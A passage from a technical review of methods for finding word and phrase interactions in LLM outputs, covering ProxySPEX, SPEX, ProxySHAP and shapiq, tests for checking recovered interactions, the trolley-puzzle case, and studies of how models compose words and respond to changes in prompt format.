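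For a text of n units, each method used α·n·log₂(n) masks, with α = 2, 4, 6 or 8. Even with few masks, ProxySPEX had a higher R² than LASSO, by roughly 15% to 25% on average across the datasets. LASSO levelled off as α grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. The tenfold reduction in queries relative to SPEX comes from the experiments on reviews and photographs.

Butler and colleagues also ran the removal test, in which each method picks the units to hide. With an additive surrogate, these are the units with the largest scores. A surrogate with interactions requires a search, because hiding either "superb" or "wonderful" alone may not change the output, while hiding both changes it a lot. ProxySPEX converts its coefficients into AND interactions and gives each group a binary variable that is 1 only if all its units stay. An integer-programming solver then finds the best set to hide according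 to the surrogate. Hiding the units ProxySPEX chose changed the model's actual output over 20% more than hiding those LASSO chose.

In this test, SPEX beat LASSO only on the reviews. Butler and colleagues say this is because SPEX had too few masks on the other datasets. That can't be the whole explanation for DROP, whose paragraphs were about as long as the reviews and got about as many masks. The outputs on DROP must also be harder for SPEX to decode.

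ProxySPEX reduces running time by less than it reduces the number of queries, because its cross-validation also takes time. It tests 18 combinations of settings with five fits each, and some fits involve 5,000 trees. On the reviews, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX overall. On the photographs, where the model was larger and each query took longer, it was about five times as fast. With a large LLM, queries should take up most of the running time, so the saving in time should be closer to the saving in queries.

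The most practical test measured interactions between attention heads instead of words. Butler and colleagues took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in total, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random selections of heads switched off. They then used ProxySPEX and LASSO surrogates to choose which heads to keep. On the 111 remaining questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate. This is stronger evidence that interactions are useful than a better fit to masked outputs, because they improved a decision on new data.

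### What each method costs

The table gives the number of queries for two lengths of text. It also gives the token count and time for a 2,500-token prompt (100 sentences of 25 tokens each) on hardware that processes 20,000 tokens a second. That speed is realistic for a model with 8 billion parameters. In the experiment with attention heads, one H100 GPU processed the 120 questions in 1.7 seconds, or about 21,000 tokens a second if a question averages 300 tokens.

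| Method | Queries, 100 units | Queries, 512 units | Tokens, 100 sentences | Time, 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group of up to five units | 79,375,496 | 290,367,762,561 | 198 billion | 115 days |
| SPEX | 31,488 | 39,168 | 79 million | 66 minutes |
| ArchDetect (pairs only) | 10,102 | 262,658 | 25 million | 21 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 5,315 | 36,864 | 13 million | 11 minutes |
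| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,329 | 9,216 | 3.3 million | 3 minutes |

The first row counts every text that keeps at most five units, including the empty text. Calculating all AND interactions of up to five units requires these queries. The times include running the LLM but not the fitting. If one placeholder replaces each masked sentence, random masks nearly halve the number of tokens, because about half the sentences shrink to a single token.

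The SPEX row lists more queries than the 20,000 that Butler and colleagues quote for 100 units. Kang and colleagues give an upper bound of C(p + 1)2ᵇ on the number of distinct masks, where C is the number of sets of hashing rows, p the number of shifts and 2ᵇ the number of masks in each shifted version. The bound is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 for 100 units and 3 × 51 × 256 = 39,168 for 512 units. They report that the true number is nearly always very close to the bound for long texts.

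The shorter formula, C·2ᵇ·t·log(n), gives 25,512 queries for 100 units with base-2 logarithms and 17,684 with natural ones, so 20,000 is a fair rounding. But the formula leaves out the unshifted masks and allows for only 33 shifts. The error-correcting code needs 40, because these codes come in fixed sizes and the next smaller one handles at most 92 units.

The advantage of ProxySPEX over SPEX shrinks as texts get longer. At α = 8, it uses a sixth as many queries as SPEX for 100 units but 94% as many for 512, because its query count grows with n·log n and SPEX's only with log n. The two methods don't reach the same accuracy with these queries, though. SPEX uses 768 bins at both lengths, and with them its average R² was only 0.76 on reviews of 256 to 511 words.

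The ProxySPEX budget is also only a rule of thumb. Butler and colleagues borrowed it from compressed sensing theory, assuming that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n. Since the masks are random, an analyst can start with a small α and add masks until R² on held-out masks stops rising. SPEX is less flexible because increasing b by one doubles the number of queries.

### When one score per unit is enough

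Someone who only wants to know which document an answer came from may not need interactions. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) trace statements in an LLM's response to sources in its prompt. They hide random selections of sources, record the log-odds of the response each time, and fit a LASSO regression, using its weights as the sources' scores. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), this can work with fewer queries than there are sources, because an LLM often relies on only a few sources for a given statement. For 100 sources, that would mean fewer than 100 queries, compared with 1,329 for the smallest ProxySPEX budget in the table.

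Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption that few sources are relevant on 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a question-answering dataset. They counted a source as relevant if hiding it alone changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. This test misses redundant sources. If two articles contain the same fact, hiding either one alone changes little, so neither counts as relevant.

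The R² of an additive fit also shows how much the fit leaves out. With enough random masks, R² approaches the share of the variance that comes from single-unit Fourier coefficients, and interactions account for the rest. For the tree with "never" and "fails", the best additive fit gives "fails" a score of 1 and "never" a score of 0, and its R² is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A low R² from a few dozen masks may be sampling error, but if it stays low as you add masks, interactions matter. LASSO and ProxySPEX both use random masks, so it makes sense to run LASSO first and reuse the outputs for ProxySPEX if the additive fit isn't good enough.

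### From paragraphs to words

Explaining a long prompt takes fewer queries if the analyst starts with large units and divides only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) both score paragraphs first, then sentences or words within the important ones.

Suppose a text has 512 words in 16 equal paragraphs, and only two paragraphs matter. The first round has 16 units, one per paragraph. The second round splits the two important paragraphs into their 64 words and keeps the other 14 paragraphs whole, which makes 78 units. By the formula with α = 2, the two rounds take 128 + 981 = 1,109 queries, compared with 9,216 if all 512 words were separate units from the start.

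Kang and colleagues point out that neither of these methods explicitly computes interactions. An analyst could compute them by running ProxySPEX in the second round, but the result would depend on whether the first round kept the right paragraphs. The first round can discard a paragraph whose praise and criticism cancel out, because such a paragraph can score close to zero. It can also discard two paragraphs that contain the same fact if it hides only one paragraph at a time. Coarse-to-fine masking is therefore safest when the relevant passage is in one place, as in a question about a single clause of a long contract.

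An analyst can also query a smaller LLM in place of the one under study. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests this along with a coarse-to-fine scheme for leave-one-out scores, and finds that smaller models' scores are less faithful to the target model. These scores may be good enough for narrowing down the paragraphs, but the final interactions should come from the model the analyst wants to explain.

### Newer estimators

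ProxySPEX needs Fourier coefficients as an intermediate step, and their number grows quickly with the depth of the trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid this step with a method called ProxySHAP. A text reaches a given leaf only if certain units are kept and certain others are hidden, and each such condition converts directly into AND interactions.

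In the example tree, the leaf with value 1 requires both words, so it adds 1 to the AND interaction of "never" and "fails". The leaf with value −1 requires "never" without "fails", so it adds −1 to "never" and +1 to the pair, which cancels the −1 when both words are present. The pair's total is 2, as before. The computation for any one interaction grows only in proportion to the size of the trees, so deep trees are no longer a problem.

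ProxySHAP can also correct for the proxy's mistakes. It estimates the interactions in the difference between the LLM's output and the proxy's prediction on every mask, using weighted averaging, and adds them to the proxy's own interactions. The result would be exact with all 2ⁿ masks, but with fewer, the correction adds random error. For Shapley interactions of up to k units estimated from m masks, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹/m. With 100 units and 5,315 masks, this ratio is about 0.02 for pairs and 1.9 for triples.

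Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 units. For larger problems, the number of masks m should be far above nᵏ⁻¹, which meant more than 10,000 masks in their experiments on medium-sized problems. The uncorrected version is better for a long prompt when only a small number of masks can be used.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP's scores were closer to the exact scores than ProxySPEX's were, often by orders of magnitude. But for most models, exact scores are available only up to about 25 units. The larger tests with exact scores used tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions, so they are weak evidence of how ProxySHAP would perform on an LLM given hundreds of sentences. In a test on CLIP with 60 to 72 units and no exact scores, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time.

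Other recent estimators use proxies or interactions internally but return only one score per unit. RegressionMSR applies the same correction to Shapley values. SurrogateSHAP (2026) fits boosted trees to find whose training images contributed to a text-to-image model. PolySHAP (2026) includes interaction terms in its regression to make the Shapley values more accurate. These methods suit someone who wants better word scores from a fixed number of queries, but they can't recover phrase interactions.

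### The shapiq library

Most of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python library introduced by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024). Despite the similar name, SHAP-IQ is only one of the estimators in the library. To explain a text, the user writes a function that takes rows of 0s and 1s, runs the LLM on the corresponding masked texts, and returns one number per row. The user also sets the number of masks, the type of score and the largest group size. The library's example for large inputs runs ProxySPEX with 2,000 masks and scores single units and pairs. That number of masks corresponds to α = 3 for 100 units but only α = 0.43 for 512 units, which is well below any α in the published comparison.

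The library's version of ProxySPEX differs from the paper's. It keeps the largest coefficients that together make up 95% of the sum of squares, leaving out the empty group, rather than a fixed number of coefficients. It then refits them with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, and doesn't check whether the refit lowers the cross-validation error. Like the library's SPEX, it reports only single units and pairs by default. If the software package for boosted trees is missing, the library prints a warning and fits a single decision tree, a much weaker proxy.

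Version 1.8.0, from October 2026, fixed an error in ProxySPEX's default score, k-SII. This is a form of the Shapley interaction index, adjusted so that the scores add up to the model's output. The code had applied the adjustment twice, so anyone with k-SII scores from an earlier version should recompute them.

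## Checking whether a recovered interaction is real

All the search methods return a list of groups even when the outputs they work from are random noise, so the groups need checking. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a few more masked texts, and to test only the groups that pass by rewriting the prompt.

### Predicting fresh masks

R² on held-out masks tests the surrogate as a whole. Its main weakness is that uniformly random masks hide about half the text. Suppose an LLM reads a 100-sentence insurance file and decides whether a claim is covered. Ten sentences each confirm one condition of the policy. Each raises f by 1, all ten together raise it by another 10, and the other 90 have no effect, so the full text scores 20. A surrogate that gives each of the ten sentences a score of 1, with no interactions, predicts 10 for the full text.

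This surrogate has an R² of 0.96 on uniformly random masks, because only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten relevant sentences. On the 100 texts that each hide a single sentence, its R² is −7.3. In 90 of those texts, the hidden sentence is irrelevant, so f is still 20 and the surrogate still predicts 10. The surrogate also misses half the score of the text the analyst wanted to explain.

Even 10,000 uniform masks of a 100-unit text will almost never include one that hides fewer than 25 units, so the analyst needs a second test set whose masks hide only a few units, with its own R². It helps to report the average error as well, because f may hardly vary when so few units are hidden, and R² can then be low even if the errors are tiny. The analyst can also compare the surrogate's prediction for the full text with the real output, which takes at most one query.

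A high R² is also weak evidence about any particular group, because a Fourier coefficient as large as 5% of the standard deviation of f adds only 0.0025 to R². The analyst can re-estimate a single group's coefficient by multiplying f by the group's parity pattern and averaging over fresh masks. With 10,000 masks, the standard error is about 1% of the standard deviation of f, so a coefficient of this size would be about five standard errors from zero.

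The masks have to be fresh because the search kept the groups with the largest estimates, some of which were large by chance. Testing only these candidates on fresh masks also reduces false alarms. If 200 candidates had no real effect, an average of about 0.5 would have estimates more than three standard errors from zero, far fewer than in a search through every small group.

### Removing the units

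The removal test starts from the full text, so it covers the region that uniform masks miss. Its two common versions are comprehensiveness, the drop in the output after the analyst removes the highest-scoring units, and sufficiency, the drop when only those units remain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists them among "several inequivalent ways" of measuring faithfulness. Another way is to check that the scores add up to the change in output, but methods designed to have this property, such as SHAP, pass automatically.

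The score a removal test can reach depends on how the model combines its inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with two functions of four inputs. For every possible order, they remove the inputs one at a time and average the drop in output over the four steps.

| Function | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.6 |
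| 0.7 · (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Removing x₁ immediately lowers the output of the "and" function by 0.7 but doesn't change the output of the "or" function, because x₂ is still present. As a result, the worst ranking of inputs for the "and" function scores higher than the best ranking for the "or" function.

Real models differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They also found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared removal scores across models without correcting for this. Their correction rescales each score to run from 0 to 1:

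normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible only for short texts. For longer texts, beam search extends a small set of the best orders one unit at a time. Rescaling by these limits can't change which of two explanation methods ranks higher on a single text, but it can change which ranks higher on average over many texts, because it gives more weight to texts whose possible scores lie close together.

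Another problem with the removal tests of Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues is that both divide the change in f by the size of f for the full text. If masking lowers a logit from 4 to 1, the result is 0.75. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged but lowers the result to 0.5. The results are therefore useful for comparing methods on one text but much less useful for comparing tasks.

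Removing the two most influential words from a purely additive model causes a large drop, so even a large drop doesn't show that the removed units interact. To test a pair, the analyst must also remove each unit separately and compute the four-term difference. Testing a group of t units requires 2ᵗ versions of the text, or 16 for four units.

The result needs a control. Sanchez and Yu describe a suitable one from a study of an inherited heart disease. Researchers mixed the gene interactions that an algorithm had found with random interactions and others from the middle of the ranking, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which were which. For text, the analyst can run the same 2ᵗ versions on random groups of the same size. If the model is reacting to the number of placeholders, the random groups will show the same apparent interaction as the candidate.

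### Repeating the search

A group that reflects the model's behaviour should return when the analyst repeats the search with different masks. Iterative random forest, a method for finding interactions in biological data, automatically repeats its search on many resampled versions of the data, scores each interaction's stability by how often it returns, and keeps only the stable ones. Sanchez and Yu use it as their example of good practice. They rate SPEX "unaddressed" on the level of evidence that includes stability, although Yu co-authored it. Their reasons concern whether experts can agree on what an interaction means, not groups that failed to return.

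Repeating the search with ProxySPEX requires no new queries, because the analyst can refit the trees many times, each time on a different random half of the existing masks. Using random halves is safer than the usual bootstrap, which draws with replacement and so can put copies of one mask on both sides of a cross-validation split. The validation would then favour overfitted trees. Refitting on the same masks with a new random seed shows how much of the variation comes from the fitting alone.

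SPEX can't work with half its masks, because the decoding needs the complete coded set. Repeating the search with new hashing rows takes as much compute as the first search, so it's usually better to check the candidates on fresh random masks. If f depends on sampled answers, running some masks several times will show how much f varies when the text doesn't change.

A real interaction can look unstable when judged by how often repeated runs return it. A coefficient exactly at the cutoff is returned about half the time, even when many runs agree on its approximate size. A single AND interaction can also be reported as different groups of tokens, because it has several equally large Fourier coefficients and small errors determine which of them pass the cutoff. One run might report "never" and "fails", and the next "never", "fails" and "impress". Comparing a group's estimated coefficient across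 all runs, including those where it missed the cutoff, avoids both problems.

A perfect return rate rules out random error but not systematic error. If two gaps in a sentence distort the model's output, they will do so in every run. At least one of the repeats should therefore hide the units differently, for example by deleting them or filling the gaps with plausible words.

### Rewriting the text

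An analyst can often test a candidate interaction with ordinary sentences instead of masked texts, which are unnatural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes this approach for judging attribution methods, using altered texts that still resemble the model's normal input. This resemblance matters most for autoregressive models.

For "Her acting never fails to impress", the analyst could replace "never" with "always" and "fails" with "manages". All four combinations are fluent. With invented values of f:

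| | "fails to impress" | "manages to impress" |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting never … | 3 | −3 |
| Her acting always … | −2 | 4 |

The interaction is 3 − (−3) − (−2) + 4 = 12. Its size can't be compared with that of an interaction measured by masking, because "always" reverses the meaning of "never" rather than removing it. But gaps in the text can't have caused the large positive value.

### The trolley puzzle

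The best-known rewriting test of a SPEX interaction uses an altered trolley problem. In the classic dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would send it towards one person instead. In Kang and colleagues' version, the trolley is heading away from the five people. The lever can still change its direction, and the only other consideration is that pulling it might strain someone who hasn't stretched. The model must say whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true or false.

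The correct answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time. To find out why, Kang and colleagues masked words in the story but not in the question. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while the last sentence, about the strain, seemed to help the model. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These four words are central to the classic dilemma, and they are one of 178,365 possible groups of four in the 47-word story. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem.

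In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. Synonyms leave the logic of the puzzle intact, so the result shows that GPT-4o mini's wrong answer depended on the wording. SPEX led to a change that fixed the answer, while changing only the words that SHAP ranked worst did not.

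The result is weaker evidence that the four words interact. If the harm came only from all four words together, replacing the two "trolleys" should have helped too. Perhaps "tram" is so close to "trolley" that the model still associates the text with the dilemma until more of the wording changes. Or perhaps "pulling" and "lever" caused most of the harm by themselves, which would produce the same two results without any four-way interaction.

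Separating these explanations requires testing more rewrites. If the two "trolleys" always change together, there are eight combinations of original words and synonyms, and Butler and colleagues describe three of them: the original, the one with only "trolley" changed, and the one with everything changed. The most informative missing version changes "pulling" and "lever" but keeps "trolley". A control that replaces four other words would show whether any rewording of the story is enough to produce the effect. Butler and colleagues also don't report how many runs they did, and one chosen example can't show how often SPEX's interactions lead to a successful fix.

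Kang and colleagues also gave the puzzle to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. Its failure rate was similar to GPT-4o mini's, but its interactions were different. Many words in the last sentence had negative effects of their own, and "you haven't yet" formed a strong three-word interaction. The first word of the story, "A", had a strong negative interaction with "trolley". Deleting the last sentence raised accuracy, but only to 20.8%. The increase is surprising because the sentence gives a reason for the correct choice, not pulling the lever. It supports the SPEX result for the sentence as a whole but doesn't test any of the interactions.

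### Planting a rule

With a real model, nobody knows the correct interactions to compare against. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) avoided this problem by training small models on artificial languages with known rules. Each model learned to tell well-formed strings from copies with one symbol changed, with 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema then checked whether the symbols connected by a rule had the strongest interactions.

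In the Identity Rule language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. The Dyck-2 language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, as in "([])", so each bracket has one true partner. For every symbol with a partner, the test ranks its interactions with all the other symbols and finds the partner's position, scaled from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random scores give an average position of about 0.5.

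The table shows results for one-layer LSTMs. The columns differ in what replaces the hidden symbols. Group ablation is the drop in output when both symbols are hidden.

| Method | Identity: zeros | Identity: from well-formed strings | Identity: from corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: sampled to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
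| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

The choice of replacement for hidden tokens often affected the scores more than the choice of method. On brackets, with the same formula and model, the Shapley interaction index scored barely above chance when vectors of zeros replaced the hidden brackets, and perfectly when brackets of the other type did. On the Identity Rule, only the two Shapley indices scored 1.00 with both kinds of sampled string, probably because they subtract the separate effects of the two symbols, which group ablation and Archipelago's group score leave in.

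Changing the bracket type works for the same reason as "always manages to impress". The string stays well formed if both brackets of a matched pair change from round to square, but not if only one does. Choosing this replacement requires knowing the rule, but sampling symbols that fit the visible ones did almost as well without that knowledge. Sampling was practical here because Jumelet and Zuidema could generate every string of the language up to a certain length.

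For brackets, perfect accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned the grammar, although the paper argues that it does. Changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a model could detect every corrupted string just by counting. The interaction scores make it unlikely that the model only counted. If it had, it would respond the same way to a bracket's true partner and to any other bracket of the same kind, so no method could have ranked the true partners first so reliably.

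The results didn't carry over to ordinary language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the same methods to RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, after fine-tuning it on CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. They measured how highly each word's interaction with its grammatical parent ranked. The crude replacements did best. Group ablation scored 0.76 with padding tokens but 0.49 with jointly sampled words, and the Shapley interaction index reached its best score, 0.75, with zeros. RoBERTa has no planted rule to check against, so a low score might mean that the model relies little on parent words rather than that the method failed. A method that succeeds on a small controlled model may still fail on a large one, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

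A later test, in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), uses a task built so that the similarity of two texts depends on the nouns they share, so the true interactions are known to be between identical nouns. The paper concludes that BiLRP, which traces the similarity score back through the network to pairs of tokens, identifies the relevant pairs accurately. A method based on second derivatives gave negative scores to many pairs. Both methods need access to the network, so the test provides no direct evidence about masking.

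Testing a method where there is nothing to find is equally useful. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses models that should have learned no connection between the classes and particular words or positions. If an attribution method still favours certain words or positions, that preference probably comes from the method. The equivalent test for interactions uses a purely additive model, which has none. Sanchez and Yu report that one version of iterative random forest kept false positives under control in simulations where genes had only separate effects.

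An analyst can also plant an interaction without training anything, by picking three units at random, adding 0.8 to every recorded output whose mask keeps all three, and running the search again. This changes the Fourier coefficient of each of the eight subsets of those units by 0.1 in magnitude. Repeating the test with smaller amounts and different groups shows how strong an interaction must be for the method to find it. The background noise is realistic because it comes from the LLM, and the test needs no new queries. However, it tests only the search. Checking whether the masked outputs reflect how the model treats ordinary text requires rewriting the text.

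### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| R² is high on random masks, but the prediction for the full text is far off | An effect needs nearly all of the text | Add masks that hide only a few units, to both the fit and the test |
| A group's coefficient is close to zero on fresh masks | Luck in the original search | Drop the group, or search again with more masks |
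| A group returns in some runs, and similar groups replace it in others | Its size is near the cutoff, or one interaction is spread over several subsets | Compare estimated sizes across all runs |
| Random groups interact as strongly as the candidate | The model is reacting to the placeholders | Change the replacement, or calibrate the outputs for each masking rate |
| Removing a group changes the output, but the four-term difference is near zero | The units matter separately | Report single-unit scores |
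| Removing either unit changes little, but removing both changes a lot | The units are redundant | Report an OR interaction |
| The group passes the masking tests, but rewriting it has no effect | The new wording keeps the same cue, or the effect exists only in masked text | Try more distant rewrites and every combination of changes |
| The search misses an interaction planted in the outputs | There are too few masks, or the group is too large | Add masks, use larger units, or report the smallest effect the search can find |

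## What the interactions show about how models combine words

An interaction that passes those checks shows only that some words jointly affect the output. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the model follows grammar or whether different models combine the same words. They first got answers to such questions by studying LSTMs.

### Agreement and default answers

A verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined how an LSTM language model predicts the number of a verb and the gender of a pronoun. They generalized contextual decomposition (CD) so that the analyst can choose which joint effects to credit to a phrase and score the network's biases separately from the words. They found that the model defaults to singular verbs and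 masculine pronouns, which it predicts with little evidence from the sentence, but needs such evidence to predict a plural or feminine form.

Some invented numbers show what a default does to the scores. Let f be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is":

| | … cabinet | … cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the … | −3 | −2 |
| The keys to the … | 2 | 3 |

The model prefers the correct verb in all four cases. Suppose f is also −3 when a mask hides the first noun in "The key to the cabinet". Then "key" gets a score of 0 even though the model correctly predicts "is", because the model defaults to "is" when the noun is hidden. A score of 0 for the subject is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores subjects.

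The two nouns don't interact either, since 3 − 2 − (−2) + (−3) = 0. Agreement between a subject and a predicted verb appears as a single-word effect because only the subject is in the input, while the verb is in the output.

The small effect of the second noun in "The key to the cabinet" reflects the grammar. Making "cabinet" plural might raise f by 6 when the text is just "The cabinet", but by only 1 after "The key to the". The opening words and the noun's number therefore have an interaction of −5, which an analyst can find only by masking or changing words like "to".

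### Long patterns built from short ones

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used CD to study how such combinations develop during training. They measured the distance between CD's vector for two words together and the sum of its vectors for each word, relative to the size of the joint vector. A value of 0 means the network simply adds the two contributions. In English text, the value was higher for words closer together in the sentence's parse tree.

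They then trained LSTMs on artificial sequences, controlling what the network had already learned. The results support the idea that an LSTM learns a long constituent by relying on its representations of the shorter ones inside it. If so, in the sentence about the keys, the network would learn the link between "keys" and "are" more easily once it could handle "to the cabinet" as a familiar unit.

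This claim is about the order of learning, so a trained model's interactions alone can't establish it. A strong interaction and its strong subsets could develop at the same time, or the larger interaction could develop first. The hierarchy of interactions that ProxySPEX relies on is therefore compatible with bottom-up learning but isn't evidence for it. The artificial data provide more direct evidence, but only for LSTMs. An LSTM reads one word at a time and has to retain the subject while reading everything that follows, whereas a transformer can attend directly to the subject.

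### Syntactic distance and idioms

*Using Shapley Interactions to Understand How Models Use Structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison with syntax to transformers by computing the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs of tokens. In autoregressive language models, pairs that were closer in the parse tree tended to interact more strongly. Tokens within idioms also had non-additive effects in both autoregressive and masked language models.

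Knowing the grammar and the usual meanings of the words in "kick the bucket" isn't enough to work out that it means "die". A strong interaction within the idiom therefore suggests that the model has stored something about the whole phrase, which is nearly the opposite of composing it from its parts. A weak interaction is also ambiguous. If a model represents "red car" by adding a vector for "red" to one for "car", it has combined the words in a regular way, but an f that is linear in that sum will show no interaction.

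An interaction score therefore measures how far the combined effect of words departs from the sum of their separate effects. Both regular composition and memorized exceptions can cause this difference. Negation is a good test case because its regular pattern isn't additive. A model that has learned what "not" does should reverse the contribution of almost any adjective after it, including in pairs it has never seen. The earlier test of CD on negation used phrases from the model's training set, so it couldn't show whether the model does this for unseen pairs.

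### Interactions that different models share

Four papers from 2026 look for general patterns in the interactions of LLMs. Two come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The other two come from Tongji University, and their corresponding authors include Wen Shen, who proved the sparsity theorem with Zhang and others. All four papers use the same framework and short texts, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent results would be. They also count a single word's effect as an order-1 interaction, so a finding about "low-order interactions" may be partly about the effects of words on their own.

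Lou and colleagues asked whether different models use the same interactions. They took 20 sentence openings from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, masked ten words in each, and compared selected pairs of 16 open models, ranging from BERT-large to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B. For each prompt, the two models in a pair had to predict the same next token, chosen because both ranked it highly. An interaction counted as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

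Between 2 and 22 interactions were shared, and 58 to 78 were not. The shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words, and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to the score of "variation".

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. The counts are consistent with about 80 interactions per model. Two random selections of 80 from the 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions would share about 3, and about half of those would have matching signs. If both models' interactions were limited to groups of up to three words, there would be only 350 possible interactions, and chance would produce about 9 matches with the same sign. The smallest overlaps are therefore little evidence of shared patterns, but the largest are more convincing.

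Models are also more likely to share small groups of words by chance. If two models each keep five of the ten single words at random, they will share 2.5 on average. If each keeps five of the 252 groups of five words, they will share only 0.1 on average. Shared interactions would therefore tend to involve fewer words even if the overlap were due only to chance.

Lou and colleagues also measure how much of the score comes from shared interactions:

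κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of other effects|)

Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 61% to 77%. Lou and colleagues describe this as more than two thirds of the prediction score, although 61% is less than that. The formula also lets positive and negative effects cancel before comparing the two sums. Suppose the shared effects are 2 and 1, and the others are 5 and −4. The sums are 3 and 1, so κ is 75%, but the shared interactions make up only 3/12 = 25% of the total strength. Whether the shared interactions dominate therefore depends on whether the cancelling effects are treated as noise. The 5 could equally come from a word and the −4 from a qualification that corrects it, as in negation.

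Older models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B had lower values. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that better models converge on common patterns. But BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, while most of the others were trained to predict the next token, so the training task may explain part of the difference. One of the advanced models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, was made by further training a LLaMA model, so it didn't become similar to LLaMA3-8B independently. Even unrelated models could have the same interactions because their training data overlaps. That data usually includes Wikipedia, which was also the source of half the prompts.

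### Changing the format of a prompt

If an interaction reflects how a model understands a phrase, it should persist when the prompt changes but the phrase does not. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests this on 50 open models with multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. The paper puts each question into five templates that differ only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::", and "A." or "A)", then compares the interactions among the words of the question and its options across templates.

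In the question about animals and eggs, the four-word interaction with "NOT" failed this test, but the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, as one would expect if the model treats "lay eggs" as a phrase.

When the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled in strength or fell to less than half their original level. Only 3% to 7% were stable by the paper's standard. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

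A 50% rate of sign reversal matches chance. The model may process the question completely differently under each template, or the reversals could come from the extraction method. Several AND-OR descriptions can fit the same outputs equally well, so a slight change in the outputs may lead the optimizer to a different one. Adding small random changes to the outputs for a single template and extracting the interactions again would show how much instability the method itself creates.

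The paper summarizes each model with a sensitivity score. For every interaction that is strong under at least one of two templates, it computes

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2]

where I₁ and I₂ are its normalized effects under the two templates, and then averages the results. A stable interaction scores close to 0, and any reversal of sign scores exactly 2, however small the effects are. The models ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

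For comparison, two unrelated sets of effects with random signs and exponentially distributed sizes would score 1.5 on average. The paper leaves out pairs in which both effects are small, which would raise that average. Real effects may be distributed differently, so 1.5 is only a rough guide, but 38 of the 50 models score above it. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any one is stable.

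Larger models did better in every series. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score | 1.684 | 1.676 | 1.606 | 1.565 | 1.454 | 1.430 | 1.268 |

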